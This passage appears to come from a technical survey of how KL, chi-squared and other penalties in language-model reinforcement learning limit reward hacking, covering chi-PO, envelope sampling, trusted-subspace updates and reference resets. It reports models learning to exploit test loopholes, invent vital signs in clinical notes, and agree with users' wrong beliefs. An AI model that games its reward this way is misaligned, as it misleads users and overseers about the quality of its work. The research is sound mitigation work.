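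This is compatible with the experiments without a penalty. In the two-behaviour model, making new outputs more likely makes old ones less likely, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on prompts other than those used in training.

### Does implicit closeness make a model safer?

A policy may stay close to the reference model without a penalty, but a developer can't rely on this to limit KL in advance. The earlier bound, that a policy's KL is at most its gain in reward divided by β, doesn't apply when β is zero.

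Real training runs can end far from the filtered model, which is the closest policy to the reference model that always earns the reward. Ending there would guarantee that no response became more than 1/a times as likely as under the reference model, where a is the reference model's acceptance rate. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, which had no penalty, the share of correct responses fell to 2.2%, although the filtered model would have been right about 44% of the time.

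The link between KL and forgetting is also weak evidence about safety, because it concerns average scores on benchmarks of general ability, which rare harmful behaviour would barely affect. Forward KL, the best predictor of forgetting, is particularly insensitive to new behaviour. If a policy does something in 9.5% of its responses that the reference model never does, and otherwise behaves the same, the forward KL is only 0.1 nats, while the reverse KL is infinite.

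Developers can still measure reverse KL when they don't penalise it. Lambert shows a training run of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with β set to zero and the KL logged throughout. The KL rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy. If such a measurement covers whole responses and the prompts of interest, the limits on rare events apply to the finished model as they would after training with a penalty.

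## Would another constraint or a moving reference work better?

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so a rare hack can become common while the KL stays small. Researchers have proposed using a divergence that grows faster, correcting the reward before training, restricting how the parameters can change, and updating the reference model during training.

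### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = (average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π) − 1

The policy that is one nat from its reference model and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top 37% of responses has the same KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of only 1.7.

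If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model is χ², an event with probability p under the reference has probability at most p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)) under the policy. When χ² is 1.7, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has at most a 0.13% chance under the policy.

### A lower bound on true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) connect this divergence to a definition of reward hacking. One of their examples is a traffic simulator where the true goal is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

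They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings true reward below the reference policy's level, at which point the correlation no longer holds.

To derive their guarantee, rescale the proxy reward P and the true reward T so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. Let c be their correlation there, and split the proxy into two parts:

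P = c · T + E

The error E has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − c² under the reference model, and no correlation with T. Its average under the policy is

average of E under π = average of (π/π₀ − 1) · E under π₀ ≤ √χ² · √(1 − c²)

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Averaging the formula for P under the policy and rearranging gives

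gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

A developer can estimate c by measuring true reward on a sample of the reference model's responses. If the right side is positive for the tuned policy, its true reward has risen.

In the earlier programming problem, the reference model is correct 2% of the time, and another 1% of its programs are wrong but pass the tests. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.81. The filtered model has a chi-squared divergence of 32 and raises the proxy by 5.7 standard deviations. The bound therefore implies that the filtered model is correct at least 43% of the time, and it is actually correct 67% of the time. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this isn't reward hacking, because 67% is well above the reference model's 2%, even though a third of the filtered model's programs are wrong.

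The bound is uninformative for policies far from the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, which is about 22,000 at ten nats. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by 65 standard deviations for the bound to be positive there. If the proxy's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, a policy at ten nats can raise the proxy by at most about 4.5 standard deviations, and the bound can't be positive beyond about 3.7 nats.

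### Why the states visited matter

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, so small changes in its actions can add up. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step had similar action probabilities but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

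They therefore measure the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound like the one above. Their action penalty is a discounted average over steps, so it can stay small while the total over a long episode becomes large. A limit on the *total* KL of an episode would also limit how far the visited states could change, by the data processing inequality.

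Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. The researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its output to estimate the probability ratios. They tested the method in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands:

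| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chat (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

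In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from including states in the penalty, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. The choice of divergence mattered more in the grid world, where the same KL penalty reached only 6.86.

In single-turn chat the two ways of measuring are equivalent, so only the divergence differs. Chi-squared's advantage there was 0.13, smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL runs. The researchers also chose the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't do. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which is a practical advantage.

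### χPO, a matching change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed dataset. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the chi-squared divergence limits how large those errors can be on the policy's responses, given how large they are on the reference model's responses.

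χPO changes one line of DPO. With w = π(y)/π₀(y), DPO sets the reward equal to β · log w plus a constant, and χPO replaces log w with w + log w. The corresponding penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence.

The extra w sharply limits how much more likely a rare response can become. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so some response must have a w of at most 1. Comparing that response with the one that has the largest w shows that, at the exact optimum, no w exceeds 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, whereas the exponential tilt's general limit is about 22,000 times.

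The same limit applies to good responses. For the probability of an excellent answer to rise from one in a billion to one in two, β would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ or less under the chi-squared penalty, while a β of 0.048 is enough under the KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty that protects against rare hacks therefore also rules out most rare good responses.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a reference model that gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also has two very rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the rest are worth 0. The dataset may contain neither rare answer, so the learned reward can score the bad one as the good one and vice versa. If that happens when each has a probability of one in 2,000 and β is 0.03, the KL optimum gives the bad rare answer almost every time, while the χPO optimum gives it less than 1% of the time and the decent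 answer 99% of the time. A larger β helps the KL optimum, but even at the best β it gives the decent answer only about 94% of the time.

The general theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of any other policy's. With n preference comparisons, the bound is on the order of √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the optimum, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the developer chooses β well.

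In their experiment, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. The win rates were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (first row), the two methods performed equally well within the noise. χPO did much better when β was too small or training went on too long. Its policies also had a much smaller KL at the same β, so some of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. The experiment is better evidence that χPO protects against badly chosen settings than that it achieves higher quality.

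### Correcting the reward first

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and improve the proxy. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, a paper from October 2026, considers a developer who can afford expert labels for only a few responses and uses them to correct an AI judge before training. Samples from the current model, the obvious choice for labeling, rarely include the unusual responses that the judge overrates. The judge's errors on those responses therefore go largely uncorrected, and training makes the responses common.

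The paper bounds the damage from an imperfect correction:

shortfall ≤ C/(2β) · variance of the judge's remaining error

As shown earlier, the shortfall in the penalised score, calculated with the true reward, equals β times the KL from the trained policy to the ideal one. Both policies are tilts of the same reference model, so this KL depends on how much the judge's remaining error varies under the tilts between them. The developer can measure that error only on the responses chosen for labelling. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any of those tilts to its probability under the labelling distribution.

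To keep C small, the method considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's. For each response, it finds the highest probability that any of the resulting tilts gives it, then rescales these values so that they sum to 1. The result is the envelope distribution, and no other labelling distribution has a smaller worst-case C. In practice, the developer first tunes a model against the uncorrected judge, then samples from it, keeping rare responses more often than common ones, to get the envelope.

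One experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled just eight notes in place of a physician, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
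|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the hack, but training barely improved the notes on this measure.

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it by the uncorrected judge's scores raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope samples instead brought it down to 2.1%. The model could give only two answers to each question, so the researchers calculated the tilts exactly, without training.

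The labels supply information that the judge lacks, so Moya and colleagues' proof that a checker's feedback alone can't separate hacks from correct answers doesn't apply to the method. The method requires an extra round of tuning as well as the labels. It also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's, which the researchers say a developer usually can't verify.

### Keeping updates in a trusted subspace

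Deng, Huang and colleagues restrict the parameters instead of the outputs in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (ICML workshop, 2026). They first fine-tune the model for a few steps on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits each change into directions, ordered by size. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient onto the few largest output directions from the clean run and discard the rest.

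The idea came from a comparison of two training runs. In the run without reward hacking, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the run with reward hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole. All the runs had a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. True reward, measured without the loophole, was:

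| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Neither the small KL penalty nor gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, although gradient regularisation had outperformed a KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. The projected runs kept their true reward for both passes. With one direction, the model had not fully exploited the loophole after 400 steps. With five or ten directions, Deng and colleagues report that it avoided the loophole only until about step 200. Judging by the batch settings, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the table may end just before those runs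 begin to fail.

A projection of this kind doesn't limit how much the outputs change, including how likely rare events become. The policy can move any distance along a trusted direction, and even a small change in parameters can greatly change the probability of a rare response. Its one advantage over a KL penalty measured on training prompts is that it restricts the parameters whatever prompt the model later receives.

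The directions are only as trustworthy as the clean examples, and a direction that helps with mathematics might also help the model exploit a loophole. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole.

### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model can hold back a long training run, because useful changes keep adding to the KL. Some developers therefore replace it from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, the rounds add up:

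π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β)

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp(n · r/β)

Running n rounds and resetting the reference to the current policy after each one gives the same policy as one round from the original model with a penalty coefficient of β/n. Each round can be short, but the total distance has no limit set in advance. With Gaussian rewards, the KL grows with the square of the increase in mean reward, so ten rounds of half a nat each end 50 nats from the original model rather than 5.

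The same thing happens with a rare hack. Suppose a hack with a one-in-a-million probability is the only response that earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of the hack by 7.4. The KL in each round is at most half a nat, but after eight rounds the policy uses the hack 90% of the time and its KL from the original model is 12 nats.

Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a single run at a weaker penalty. After 1,200 steps, the two had reached roughly the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. The optimum can't explain this difference, so they attribute it to the path training takes.

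ProRL, NVIDIA's method for long training runs, is a prominent example of resetting the reference. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover ProRL), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL from the fixed reference eventually dominates the objective. *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages with a β of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, the team usually copied the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored state.

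Extending the first stage without a reset caused a sharp drop in coding scores, while training continued to improve after a reset. By the end, pass@1 had improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8%, partly because the original model had put its answers in the wrong format. The researchers also changed the data, rewards and number of samples between stages, so the final gains don't measure the effect of resets. Even in the first-stage comparison, the reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser. Because β was so small, clearing the optimiser may have mattered as much as replacing the reference model.

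Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, use a moving reference in DPO. Their trust-region DPO either copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals or moves the reference model's weights part of the way towards the policy's at every step. They suggest that ordinary DPO struggles to reverse an early fall in the probability of good responses because its loss flattens as training proceeds. Resetting the reference model to the current policy makes the loss steeper again.

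With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, copying the policy into the reference at intervals raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 18.2% to 27.7%. The speed of the updates matters. On Reddit summaries with a smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from copying every 512 steps in 47% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 42%. When the reference instead moved 80% of the way to the policy at each step, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries in only 19% of comparisons and DPO's in 75%.

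Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method relaxes the constraint to the original model, and argue that moving away is fine if quality improves. Losing the fixed reference is more serious for safety, because the limits on rare events then apply relative to the latest reference model, which may already have learned a hack. In the eight-round example, after another reset, continuing the hack would add no KL, while returning to the original behaviour would add 2.3 nats.

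A developer can use a moving reference and a fixed one together. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies image generators, warns that a reference that follows the policy too closely allows drift, which can worsen reward hacking. Its method adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the fixed pretrained model, and adjusts the penalty's strength according to the reward. Changing the divergence doesn't replace a fixed reference. *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) uses a chi-squared penalty but measures it from a new copy of the policy at each iteration, so it limits how far the policy moves in each step but not in total.

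### Using several reference models

Another option is to penalise a weighted average of the KL divergences from several fixed models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum, which is the usual exponential tilt with the single reference model replaced by the weighted geometric mean of all the references, rescaled to sum to 1.

A geometric mean gives more influence to low probabilities than an ordinary average does. The two OLMo models answered 39% and 3% of harmful requests unsafely. If they differ only in how often they do so, a reference that combines them with equal weights would answer 12% unsafely, compared with 21% for an ordinary average. If any one model gives a response zero probability, the combined reference does too, much as in the pessimistic imitator. The work is theoretical, and training would require running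 every reference model.

### Which failures remain

| Change | Failure it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | Rare hacks becoming common | Also holds back rare good answers |
| Envelope sampling | Judge errors on rare responses | Expert labels and an extra round of tuning |
| Trusted subspace | Shortcuts that clean training doesn't strengthen | Clean examples and less freedom to learn |
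| Reference resets | Stalled training | No fixed limit on total movement |
| Several references | Faults that only some of the models have | Running all the models |

Changing the divergence doesn't help with hacks that the reference model already produces. Like KL, any penalty that averages a function of the probability ratio has an optimum that keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses the same as in the reference model. Hacks that earn the same reward as correct responses therefore keep their share of the accepted responses to each prompt. Better labels can lower that share by giving hacks and correct responses different rewards.

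A stricter constraint can also preserve more of a fault that the reward would otherwise correct. A policy limited to a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 from the base OLMo model must still answer at least 24% of the harmful requests unsafely, compared with 18% under the same limit on KL. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further, but only in the direction that the reward favours. Using several references helps only if at least one of them lacks the fault. If the judge and the people labelling responses also miss the fault, none of these methods can reliably remove it.
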